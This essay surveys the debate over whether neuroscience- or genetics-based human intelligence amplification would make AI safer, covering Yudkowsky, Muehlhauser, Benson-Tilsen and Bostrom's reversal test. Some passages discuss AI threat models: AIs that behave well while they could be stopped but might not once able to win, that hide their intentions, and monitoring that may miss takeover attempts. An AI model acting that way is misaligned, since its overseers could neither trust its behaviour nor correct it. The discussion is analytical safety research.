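# Intelligence amplification through neuroscience and its effect on AI safety

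## What intelligence amplification is, and how it became a question for AI safety

Intelligence amplification means deliberately raising human cognitive ability through drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain, implants, genetics, or computer simulation of a brain. Some writers call it cognitive enhancement or augmentation, and many shorten "human intelligence amplification" to HIA. People have many reasons to want it that are unrelated to AI. Since about 2008, though, a small group of people worried about advanced AI has debated whether it would help, because smarter people might work out how to make powerful AI safe but might also build it sooner.

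### Intelligence, IQ and the far end of the curve

The most explicit definitions come from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplification and writes online as tsvibt. He acknowledges that they are vague. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) defines intelligence as a person's ability to solve problems where the limit is thinking, rather than strength, stamina or money. This includes mathematics, engineering, judgement, wisdom, creativity, philosophical ability, charisma, memory and empathy, but not kindness, conscientiousness, determination or emotional regulation. Amplification is any method that increases a living person's intelligence, or that makes some future people more intelligent than they would have been by default. The definition includes future people because the genetic methods he favours act on people who do not yet exist.

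In practice he falls back on IQ, the score on standard intelligence tests, which is scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. He uses it because nobody can easily increase a trait that is hard to measure. He accepts that IQ is far from capturing everything in his definition, and that raising only what tests measure could distort people in some way.

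The broad definition of intelligence includes wisdom, but there is no accepted test of wisdom that could guide selection or training, so a method that works will most likely be one that raises IQ. Anyone who expects amplification to make people wiser has to show that raising IQ also raises wisdom, which the definition does not establish.

Strong amplification means a large gain in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen imagines 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius, or a genius world class. His earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, set a higher target of many people 7 standard deviations above the mean, a level that is extremely rare on a bell curve. He chose that target because he thinks making AI safe involves philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve in the few decades available.

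| SD above the mean | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | about 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | about 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |

Nobody can check the bottom rows, because ordinary tests stop well short of 190 and real ability may not follow the curve that far out. Even the row for 145 is uncertain, since a small change in the assumed average greatly changes how many people fall above it. In the discussion beneath Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay, estimates of that number ranged from 1 million to 11 million, depending on the world average participants assumed.

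Weak amplification means a gain of a few IQ points. If everyone gained 3 points, the number of people above 145 would nearly double, but the smartest person would be only 3 points ahead of the smartest person today. Whether that is useful depends on whether the hard problems need a larger number of very bright people or people who are brighter still.

### The routes

Researchers discuss five main routes to intelligence amplification. Drugs such as stimulants alter brain chemistry. Brain stimulation passes weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull. Implants put electrodes into brain tissue to read signals, write them, or connect neurons that aren't naturally connected. Genetic methods edit the brain cells of adults or, more ambitiously, shape the genomes of future children. Benson-Tilsen, in *New cause area* (2026), calls the second kind reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents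 make genomic choices for their children. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer and then improve the copy as software.

He dismisses drugs and most forms of stimulation as too weak for his purpose. He is more interested in implants, considers emulation the riskiest method, and sees reprogenetics as the one he expects to work. His ranking rests on a distinction between two ways of finding out what makes a brain intelligent. Engineers can try to understand thinking well enough to improve the machinery, as emulation requires, or they can copy nature by identifying the genetic variants that intelligent people tend to carry and using them without understanding how they work.

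What Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law is a general reason to expect simple tweaks to disappoint. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably would not have increased reproductive success overall. An easy boost to intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback or be something evolution could not produce. He sees several ways round this. Modern people can tolerate drawbacks that their ancestors could not, such as a brain that burns more calories. They can use things evolution lacked, such as metal and electric power. They can select more strongly than evolution did. They may also care more about intelligence than about leaving descendants. The law is a reason to ask which of these exceptions a proposed method relies on.

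### The AI side of the question

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable, whether or not it makes them safer. Much capabilities research aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at almost all such work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

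In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, researchers at Forethought see a serious chance that AI far smarter than humans will arrive within the coming decade. They describe a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that the outcome is all or nothing and depends on alignment, but they think preparation has to cover much more. Benson-Tilsen holds a stark version of the common view. He assumes that alignment is extremely hard and that everyone dies if anyone builds genuine AGI before someone has solved it. Much of the debate about amplification takes place among people who share those premises. Many of the arguments, both for and against amplification, are likely to be weaker for readers who don't.

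### The debate from 2008 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the alignment organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about the choice between AI and human enhancement in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he did not expect techniques for enhancing people beyond the human range to arrive in time. As an extreme case, he discussed scanning a brain neuron by neuron, running the scan as an emulation and then improving it. He argued that this would take more computing power, and probably far better cognitive science, than building an AI. He compared it to inflating a living bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aeroplane.

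He also saw little use in modest gains. He argued that raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not raise the upper limit of available intelligence, and that the same effort might do more good if it went into finding someone already extremely smart and putting them to work. He feared that larger gains could damage the augmented person's sanity, and could endanger everyone else if that person turned out to be malicious and creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Still, he said he was not strongly confident that AI was the easier or safer approach, and that he might change jobs if a good enough amplification technique appeared.

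Others were more hopeful. In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief limit on the rate of progress. The same year, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk. As evidence, supporters noted that countries with higher average IQ have more atheists and better-rated political institutions, and that people with higher test scores avoid some cognitive biases, though far from all. Critics soon objected that rich countries have better schools, health care and government, so good government may produce the scores and not the reverse. One commenter thought that the worst risks come from moderately intelligent, well-meaning people, in which case making more of them would add to the danger. According to the Oxford Martin School's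 *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already argued that the growth of knowledge endangers humanity and that enhancing cognition would make matters worse.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, examined the question more systematically in 2013. He supposed that within a couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four lasting states: friendly AI (roughly what people now call aligned AI), unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to prevent AGI. He wanted friendly AI, and asked whether speeding up amplification would make it more likely. He thought five considerations were relevant.

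One was the difficulty of the problem. Perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build friendly AI, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build unfriendly AI given a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 SD above the mean, or about 1 person in 80 billion, so no such team could form without amplification or emulation. If friendly AI does require such a team, that more or less settles the matter. Muehlhauser doubted that it does. He thought people in the 130–170 range could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against the easier task of building unfriendly AI.

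He did not explain how he arrived at those years, and his estimate depends heavily on the proviso. If superintelligence could arrive within a decade, 50 years would be available only if people stopped AI development. A reader pointed out another gap at the time. Even if a team with IQs around 150 could succeed, it would still matter how often such a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded, and whether a team with IQs around 200 would make that mistake less often.

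Amplification might also favour friendly AI if its developers kept the technology secret and gave it only to friendly AI researchers. Muehlhauser thought this would be very hard to arrange. The one exception he could imagine was a technique with a serious side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, which people devoted to friendly AI might accept but the wider AI community might refuse. Benson-Tilsen has since assumed that amplification would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and ethically fraught.

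Muehlhauser accepted the researcher Carl Shulman's point that with cleverer designers, AI development would depend more on understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. But he doubted that the effect was big enough to change the final outcome.

Muehlhauser was more worried about rationality. He was not convinced that amplification would raise people's rationality and philosophical ability along with their IQ, so that more of them would see the danger of AGI and act sensibly. He thought that if normal smart people failed to build friendly AI in the time he allowed, they would probably lack rationality and philosophical skill, not IQ, and he was not confident that either improves predictably beyond an IQ of about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality diverge, and said he knew too many high-IQ people whose ideas about which AI would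 be good to build seemed absurd to him. The only contrary evidence he gave was that atheism increases with IQ past 140, but a commenter pointed out that the study he had linked compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones and did not measure IQ.

Muehlhauser gave the most weight to this worry about philosophical skill and to economic growth. Powerful amplification would spread widely and speed up the economy and science, including AI. Whether that is good depends on whether a slower-growing world has a better chance of reaching friendly AI first. He leaned, "sadly", towards thinking that it does. He presented this as a quick sketch, noted that colleagues including Yudkowsky disagreed with parts of it, and thought he might change his mind.

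### The revival

Yudkowsky, meanwhile, moved the other way. On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *Why would making humans smarter help?* presents amplification as the option, among several, that he and his co-author Nate Soares currently find most promising once the world has halted the race to superintelligence. In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen published the first of two essays, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, in which he argued that amplification would probably lower the risk from AGI. The first reason he lists is deference, since Yudkowsky says so and nearly everyone else whose thinking on the subject he somewhat trusts seems to agree. Agreement within this circle is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest, because some of them are following others. In the second essay, from January 2026, he collected every reason he could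 think of why he might be wrong.

In March 2026 Benson-Tilsen was still complaining that the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, had almost nothing on amplification. Funding has started on a small scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, announced a 2026 round of $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with Benson-Tilsen among the people recommending grants. The organisers describe enhancement as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", economically and ecologically. Unlike Yudkowsky's reason for amplification, this hope of competing with AI does not depend on anyone solving alignment. It would also require more from the technology, because AI keeps improving while a one-time gain in IQ stays fixed.

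### What the answer depends on

Muehlhauser and Benson-Tilsen lean in opposite directions, but most of their disagreement comes from a few unknowns, including how large the gains could be and how soon they could arrive. If the important decisions come before 2060 and need exceptional minds, neither a drug that adds 3 IQ points next year nor a generation of geniuses in 2060 would help much.

The effect on AI safety also depends on which research amplification speeds up most. If alignment and capabilities research both ran twice as fast, whichever was going to finish first would still finish first, only sooner. To improve the odds that alignment finishes first, amplification has to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or make people more willing to hold capabilities research back.

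That willingness raises the question of whether intelligence brings judgement. If it does, smarter people should see dangers sooner and be better at agreeing to avoid them. Otherwise, the result is what Benson-Tilsen calls "more capable but not wiser", and Muehlhauser's doubt about what happens past an IQ of 140 becomes the central problem. One participant in the discussion of the 2026 essay said the most salient crux was how strategically competent people would be after a large amplification.

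## The argument that smarter people would make AI safer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want smarter people to work on alignment, but speed is not their main reason. They think the problem has a solution, and that today's researchers could settle on a false one without noticing. No strongly amplified person exists, so their case rests on reasoning and on comparisons with the history of science. It has four steps:

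1. Alignment has to work the first time it really matters.
2. Present researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from a plausible one.
3. People slightly beyond the best scientists in history might be able to.
4. Such people would start with ordinary human motives, which AI systems do not have.

They attach a condition, that the race to superintelligence has to stop first, because even amplified researchers would need years or decades.

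### Only one real test

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it could do both. Researchers can experiment safely only in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second.

Their supporting material, quoted in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* on LessWrong, illustrates the gap with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town. You learn little, because the townspeople can still throw him out, and he knows it. Similarly, good behaviour from an AI that could not win a fight is weak evidence about how an AI that could win would behave. Researchers might simulate the opportunity, but whether the simulation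 resembles the real thing depends on an untested theory of the AI's mind. Designers of space probes face a similar gap and sometimes succeed, but they can rely on well-understood physics.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion was unconvinced, arguing that there will be a long line of AIs like Bob, each a little more capable than the last and with a little more responsibility. For disaster to come without warning, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects failures to grow in size, so that if humanity loses, it will have "had many shots and missed them all". Others replied that researchers will improve their monitoring after each failure, but won't learn whether the improved monitoring catches a takeover attempt until an AI is capable of one.

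Evidence can settle part of this dispute. If AI systems keep misbehaving in mild and visible ways before they misbehave in serious ones, the researcher's view gains support. One participant on the pessimistic side said that near-zero failures on safety tests within a model's abilities would shift their expectations, though probably not their overall conclusion. But no experiment can safely test the final step from an AI that cannot take over to one that can.

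The strength of the case for amplification depends on who is right. If people can learn from a series of survivable failures, alignment becomes more like ordinary engineering, which needs patience and money more often than genius. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical reply to the book, goes further and suggests that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, with each generation aligning a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

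### Telling a real solution from a plausible one

Most scientific mistakes are survivable. A researcher may hold on to a theory after experiments contradict it, but eventually the researcher or the next generation gives it up. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the slowness of this process as a human weakness rather than a law of nature. They think people lack calibration, a match between how sure they are and how often they are right. On alignment, they think a researcher's sense of having found the answer is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

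Proponents of this argument compare today's researchers with alchemists. A medieval alchemist who thought he could turn lead into gold and a modern physicist who can do it with nuclear reactions are in very different states of knowledge. In principle, each should be able to tell which state he is in, but the alchemists reliably fooled themselves.

The example shows that clever people can be confidently wrong together for a very long time, but it is much less clear that they were wrong because they weren't intelligent enough. Isaac Newton, whose intelligence nobody doubts, practised alchemy for years. Later chemists were no smarter than the alchemists, but they had better instruments, a theory of elements, and a habit of publishing results that others could repeat. One could therefore read the same history as a case for better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even Newton fell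 below the level of intelligence they have in mind, and that the chemists' methods relied on repeated trials, which the first step of their argument rules out.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of someone who needed far less help from experiment. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They accept that he had evidence, but argue that he found the right answer from faint early signs, whereas most scientists would have needed overwhelming proof.

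So a human mind can, at least occasionally, get a deep theory right from very little data. To know whether Einstein's confidence was well calibrated, though, we would have to count his failures too, and he spent much of his later life on a unified field theory that did not succeed. Other confident theorists, now mostly forgotten, also had ideas that failed. And physicists did not have to take Einstein's word for general relativity, because they could test it without endangering anyone.

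Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields, and when they expected to succeed, they would. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how large a step is. In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". When someone asked how the augmented people would then solve the problem, he replied that they could solve it however they liked once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't, and that any group still in need of his hints should augment further. His standard is therefore how people perform, not their IQ, so nobody can say in advance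 how much amplification would be enough.

Researchers could at least measure this kind of performance by asking amplified people how sure they are of their answers to hard problems, then comparing their confidence with the results. But even a perfect record would come from problems with checkable answers, and everyone else would have to trust that it carried over to a problem whose answer nobody can safely check. This is the same gap between Before and After, now applied to people. The gap may well be smaller for people than for AI, since a well-calibrated person has no obvious reason to become badly calibrated when the subject changes to alignment. Experts do misjudge how far their skill extends, though, and the argument depends on calibration extending far beyond the problems used to test it.

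The second step also applies to the people who make the argument. If very bright people are poor judges of their own reasoning in new fields, that is a reason to doubt their confidence that alignment is nearly hopeless at present. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of the book, argues that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. A defender answered with a puzzle about the last digit of 139 factorial, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. Someone might treat all ten digits as equally likely until they notice that one of the numbers being multiplied is 10, so the last digit must be 0.

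The defender is right that a question can feel open just because someone has not yet seen the decisive point. But nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence in a few seconds, as anyone can with the factorial. Yudkowsky and Soares are more modest about amplification itself, saying only that it deserves much more investment than it gets and that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

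### Starting with human motives

People have long hoped to hand alignment over to something smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for amplified humans over AI, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous and people could not check its answer. Amplified humans, they argue, come "pre-aligned". They would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive today have the same basic prosocial motives as the rest of us. An AI that sounds friendly may have nothing like those motives. Amplified researchers would need only enough ability to work out how to build a truly aligned superintelligence, so they would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

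A person with an IQ of 180 probably wants things closer to what other people want than a language model does. But ordinary human motives include ambition, loyalty to one's own group and the desire to win, and people vary a great deal. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a "god emperor test": would someone with unlimited power still keep democratic institutions in charge? The author thinks most people would fail, including ethical ones, and recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

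Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of someone who behaves well under supervision but might behave badly without it is a human, Bob. We can't read a person's motives directly from their brain any more than we can read an AI's, so we judge people by how they have behaved, usually when others could still stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a team assigned to build superintelligence could try to seize power, but they think the danger is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly and their institution is well designed.

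So the fourth step depends on a moderate rise in ability leaving a person's motives roughly unchanged. Researchers could partly test this by comparing the values of people at the top of the present range of ability with everyone else's, and by tracking the personalities of people who receive implants or other treatments. Neither test would provide much evidence about people beyond the present range, and different methods of amplification might affect motives differently.

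All four steps also assume that solving alignment would bring safety. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute disputes this in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control. He also thinks that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, a brilliant team that solved alignment would have removed one danger and perhaps made others more likely. The team would also have to decide who gets to use the result.

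### More brainpower across society

In his first essay, Benson-Tilsen argues more broadly that amplification would lower existential risk by raising the abilities of many people across many fields, even though most of them would never work on alignment. His intuition is that giving people more power to understand and change the world usually turns out well, though he names exceptions, including leaded petrol and AI capabilities research.

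His most general argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw steady power from it. He argues that the same asymmetry holds for AI. People trying to build AGI can fail repeatedly and learn each time, whereas people trying to build it safely get one attempt. A problem that allows only one attempt has to be solved by thinking, so extra thinking power should help good projects more than bad ones.

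But a project that needs more ideas does not necessarily gain more from extra brainpower. Even if aligning AGI takes ten times as many hard ideas as building it, speeding up both equally does not change which finishes first. Benson-Tilsen's conclusion follows more easily if there is a threshold, so that ordinary people can build AGI but can never align it. His argument therefore needs something like Muehlhauser's team of people with IQs above 200, or Yudkowsky's people who no longer fool themselves. Historians could look for such thresholds in other technologies by asking whether safety lagged because nobody knew what to do or because nobody would pay for it.

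He answers several objections by arguing that the problems they raise also take intelligence to solve. If someone says that many of the smarter people would go into capabilities research, he agrees that this is a problem, but says that fixing it is hard and needs brainpower. If someone says that the world needs wisdom more than cleverness, he answers that wisdom is a difficult cognitive task too. This makes his position hard to refute, because almost any obstacle becomes a reason for more intelligence. But the reply works only where people are held back by a lack of good ideas, and sometimes they know what to do and do not want to do it.

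Benson-Tilsen also doubts the sincerity of some critics. He says that if they really believed society reliably turns extra ability into harm, they should be spending all their time fixing society. But some of them may sincerely believe this and still work on other things.

#### Would abundance make AGI less tempting?

People who want AGI usually promise cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap energy and general prosperity. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of additional geniuses were already providing these things, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, and the gamble would be harder to justify in public. *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* suggests that a visibly fast and promising route to amplification might weaken the motive to build AGI even before it produced results.

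A richer society would also have more of what he calls slack, meaning spare resources and attention. It could spend more on monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. It might also treat clever children better. He suspects that bullying and isolation push some of them towards ambitious solitary projects such as AI, though he does not know whether this applies to 4% or 40% of them. As evidence that abundance improves people's aims, he points to the centuries-long trend towards better health, less war and more liberty.

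That same trend produced the AI industry. The richest societies in history are the ones building AGI, so prosperity so far has not made them want it less. The argument depends on people wanting AGI mainly for benefits that smarter humans could provide instead. Some developers want profit, or to beat a rival, or to see whether it can be done. Even those who want cures may prefer software, which they can copy a million times, over exceptionally intelligent people, who take about twenty years to grow up. Interviews with developers and investors could reveal some of their motives. It would also be informative if investment in AI for some field ever fell because human researchers there had made a breakthrough.

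#### Would smarter leaders and critics change minds?

Most leaders of AI companies do not want to die. Benson-Tilsen infers that they would not build AGI if they fully understood that it would kill them, and that greater intelligence makes such things easier to understand. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood is afraid as soon as they see the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Anyone who understands infection recoils from a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible. Benson-Tilsen expects sufficiently intelligent AI researchers to react to their own work just as immediately.

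He accepts that clever people deceive themselves, but argues that this is easier with distant, abstract dangers than with close, concrete ones, and that understanding a danger makes it feel closer. This assumes that the danger is as great as he thinks and that leaders ignore it because they don't understand it. A leader who understood it perfectly might still go ahead with developing AI, believing that a more careless rival would otherwise develop it first. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised a simpler objection, that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are working on the problem now.

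His last argument is called "proof by intimidation". Today a capabilities researcher can dismiss outside critics as less clever or less well informed. That would be much harder if there were many people who were obviously smarter and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said that AGI must not be built. He thinks that even if some amplified people joined the AI companies, public opinion would turn against them.

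This is an argument from authority, and it would work just as well if the amplified people were wrong. It assumes that they would agree with one another, that they would agree with Benson-Tilsen, and that other people would recognise their superiority and defer to them. If most of them decided that AGI was safe enough, the same deference would speed up its development. The last assumption is the easiest to test now, for example by measuring whether warnings from eminent scientists change the minds of AI researchers.

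### Is the present level of intelligence the safest one?

Benson-Tilsen also offers what he calls a three-line proof, while admitting that it is not one. Making people less smart would not reduce existential risk, it is unlikely that the present level happens to be the best, and so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He takes the idea from Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, an article on the ethics of enhancement by two philosophers. They assume a method that is medically safe and affordable, and ask whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Their argument runs as follows:

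1. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would have good consequences. Most people say no.
3. Anyone who rejects both changes must think that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Out of all the possible levels, very few are local optima, so without a special reason it is unlikely that we happen to be at one.
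5. Anyone who rejects both changes therefore owes an explanation. If there isn't one, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

The bias is well documented. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with unreliable service, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable option.

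The test shifts the burden of proof, and people can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of height. People can reasonably oppose both making everyone four inches taller and making everyone four inches shorter, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are.

Benson-Tilsen's version of the test is weaker than Bostrom and Ord's, because it replaces "good overall" with "lower risk of extinction". A less intelligent world might have worse medicine and more poverty but a better chance of surviving AI, since fewer people could build it. On the bell-curve figures given earlier, if everyone lost 15 IQ points, the number of people above 145 would fall from about 11 million to about 250,000. Alignment research would suffer too, but people who think that AGI is much easier to build than to control might still expect the danger to shrink. The test doesn't work against them,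 because they aren't defending the status quo. Muehlhauser similarly thinks that slower economic growth might be safer. Bostrom and Ord accept that someone can pass the test by preferring a change in the opposite direction. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so his position may pass.

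Benson-Tilsen himself gives another reply in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws, regulators and social habits have adapted to people's current level of intelligence, and to some extent they keep dangerous technology in check. A rapid change in intelligence would disrupt them. The current level might therefore be better than a rapid change in either direction, even if it isn't the best level in the long run.

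Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar objection, which they call transition costs. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and governments their tax codes, but these changes happen once and the benefits last forever. This is a good answer for curricula but not for extinction, because one such disaster during the transition would cancel all the later benefits.

Bostrom and Ord then extend the test with a version meant to include transition costs. Imagine that a poison in the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage, and that a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will gradually become smarter than they ever were. Almost everyone would say they should not poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people should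 also want the therapy if there had never been any poison, since the end result is the same.

But the damage in this story is mild and the recovery gradual, so our reaction to it is evidence about small, slow gains. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord accept that the simpler test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Strong amplification would be such a change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in reply to Bostrom and Ord, argues against genetic enhancement altogether.

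The adaptation objection is mostly about speed, so its strength depends on the method of amplification. Reprogenetics would produce amplified people one birth cohort at a time, and schools, courts and regulators would have about two decades to prepare before the first of them grew up. An implant that added 40 points within a year would leave them almost no time to prepare.

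## The argument that smarter people would make AI more dangerous

Smarter people would work on many things besides alignment, including AI itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected improvements in human cognition to speed up progress on machine intelligence, the control problem (his name for keeping a superintelligence under human control) and many other kinds of technical and economic work. The argument against amplification is that it would speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work.

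Benson-Tilsen, who supports amplification, gives the fullest version of this argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He lists his points as possibilities and doesn't believe many of them as worded, though he says some give him "real pause". In *New cause area*, published two months later, he still thought amplification would reduce existential risk, but said he wasn't sure.

### Differential progress

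Bostrom proposed a test for such cases in 2002. He thought people could rarely prevent a profitable technology permanently but could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In the 2014 book he applied this to advanced nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules. He wanted superintelligence to come first because it could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce those of superintelligence.

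In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon widened the idea from technologies to all knowledge, defining differential progress as advancing risk-reducing knowledge faster than risk-increasing knowledge. Amplification adds to both kinds, so whether it counts as differential progress depends on which it advances faster. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, therefore lists slowing cognitive enhancement among the policies that decision-makers might consider.

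To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI needs 20 years of research, alignment needs 30, and governments need 12 calendar years to agree on a lasting treaty against dangerous AI. Without amplification, the treaty takes effect in year 12, eight years before anyone could build dangerous AI, so alignment researchers have all the time they need.

Now suppose amplification doubles the speed of all research from the start but doesn't speed up diplomacy. Dangerous AI arrives in year 10 and alignment in year 15, in the same order as before. But the treaty still takes until year 12, which is now two years too late.

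Speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research may not change which comes first either. If alignment research ran twice as fast and capabilities research 1.5 times as fast, dangerous AI would still arrive in year 13.3, before alignment was solved in year 15. For alignment to be solved first, its speed-up would have to be more than 1.5 times that of capabilities research, because it started with 1.5 times as much work.

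The start date matters too. If research doubled in speed only from year 4, dangerous AI would arrive in year 12, at the same time as the treaty. With any later start, the treaty would come first. So even a uniform speed-up does no harm in this example once the treaty is in place.

### How much of the work is thinking?

The example assumes that diplomacy gains nothing from amplification while research gains a lot. The real difference would depend on how much of each task consists of thinking, since amplification does not make concrete set faster or parliaments meet more often. Computer engineers use a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a task that is thinking, and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. Then:

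speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

To see why, take a task that takes one year. The part that isn't thinking, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the thinking part shrinks from p to p/s. The new duration is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one.

If people thought three times as fast, a task that is 90% thinking would run 2.5 times as fast, but a task that is 30% thinking would run only 1.25 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the first task would run only 10 times as fast and the second about 1.4 times as fast.

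The table applies the formula to the invented example, assuming that thinking makes up 90% of the work on alignment and 30% of the work on the treaty. It uses two different shares for AI research.

| | No amplification | Thinking 3 times as fast, AI research 90% thinking | Thinking 3 times as fast, AI research 30% thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | year 12 | year 9.6 | year 9.6 |
| Dangerous AI | year 20 | year 8 | year 16 |
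| Alignment | year 30 | year 12 | year 12 |

Amplification is a disaster in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it is a success even if the treaty fails. With these numbers, the treaty comes too late if thinking makes up more than 78% of AI research, and alignment is finished before dangerous AI arrives if thinking makes up less than 60%.

The formula assumes that amplified people do the same thinking faster, so it leaves out the threshold that supporters have in mind, where only strongly amplified people can solve alignment. If that is true, the table's "year 30" should be "never".

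### Blue-sky research and large-scale training

Benson-Tilsen places capabilities research on a spectrum from "Blue" to "Red". Blue is blue-sky research that looks for new ideas about how minds work, while Red research uses huge training runs to scale up ideas that have already shown promise. He accepts that a single dimension simplifies a lot.

Blue-sky research is mostly thinking, so he guesses that amplification would speed it up more than most other work. It is also hard to regulate, because people can do it by talking and using ordinary computers, whereas large training runs need chips, power and cooling that inspectors can find. Blue-sky research would be hard even to define in law. He suspects that puzzles, ambition and the chance to work alone attract very clever people to it. He thinks many small groups now work separately, and that a few good ideas could bring them together and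 cause a burst of progress, while alignment has fewer such groups to combine.

His own account contains a partial reply. He thinks that, at any given time, large-scale training is the work most likely to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Large-scale training is limited less by ideas, so amplification would help it less directly. That puts the nearest danger closer to the right-hand column of the table, though blue-sky research matters more over decades. The reply is therefore good if scaling up present methods will lead to AGI, but poor if AGI still needs several new ideas.

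Large-scale training could still benefit indirectly from amplification, because its money and status attract people. Benson-Tilsen notes that people have flocked to it in recent years even though warnings about AI were already widespread. Children who received amplification would grow up hearing the same warnings and could be drawn by the same salaries. Companies with concentrated wealth could also deliberately recruit amplified people more easily than a scattered field like blue-sky research could.

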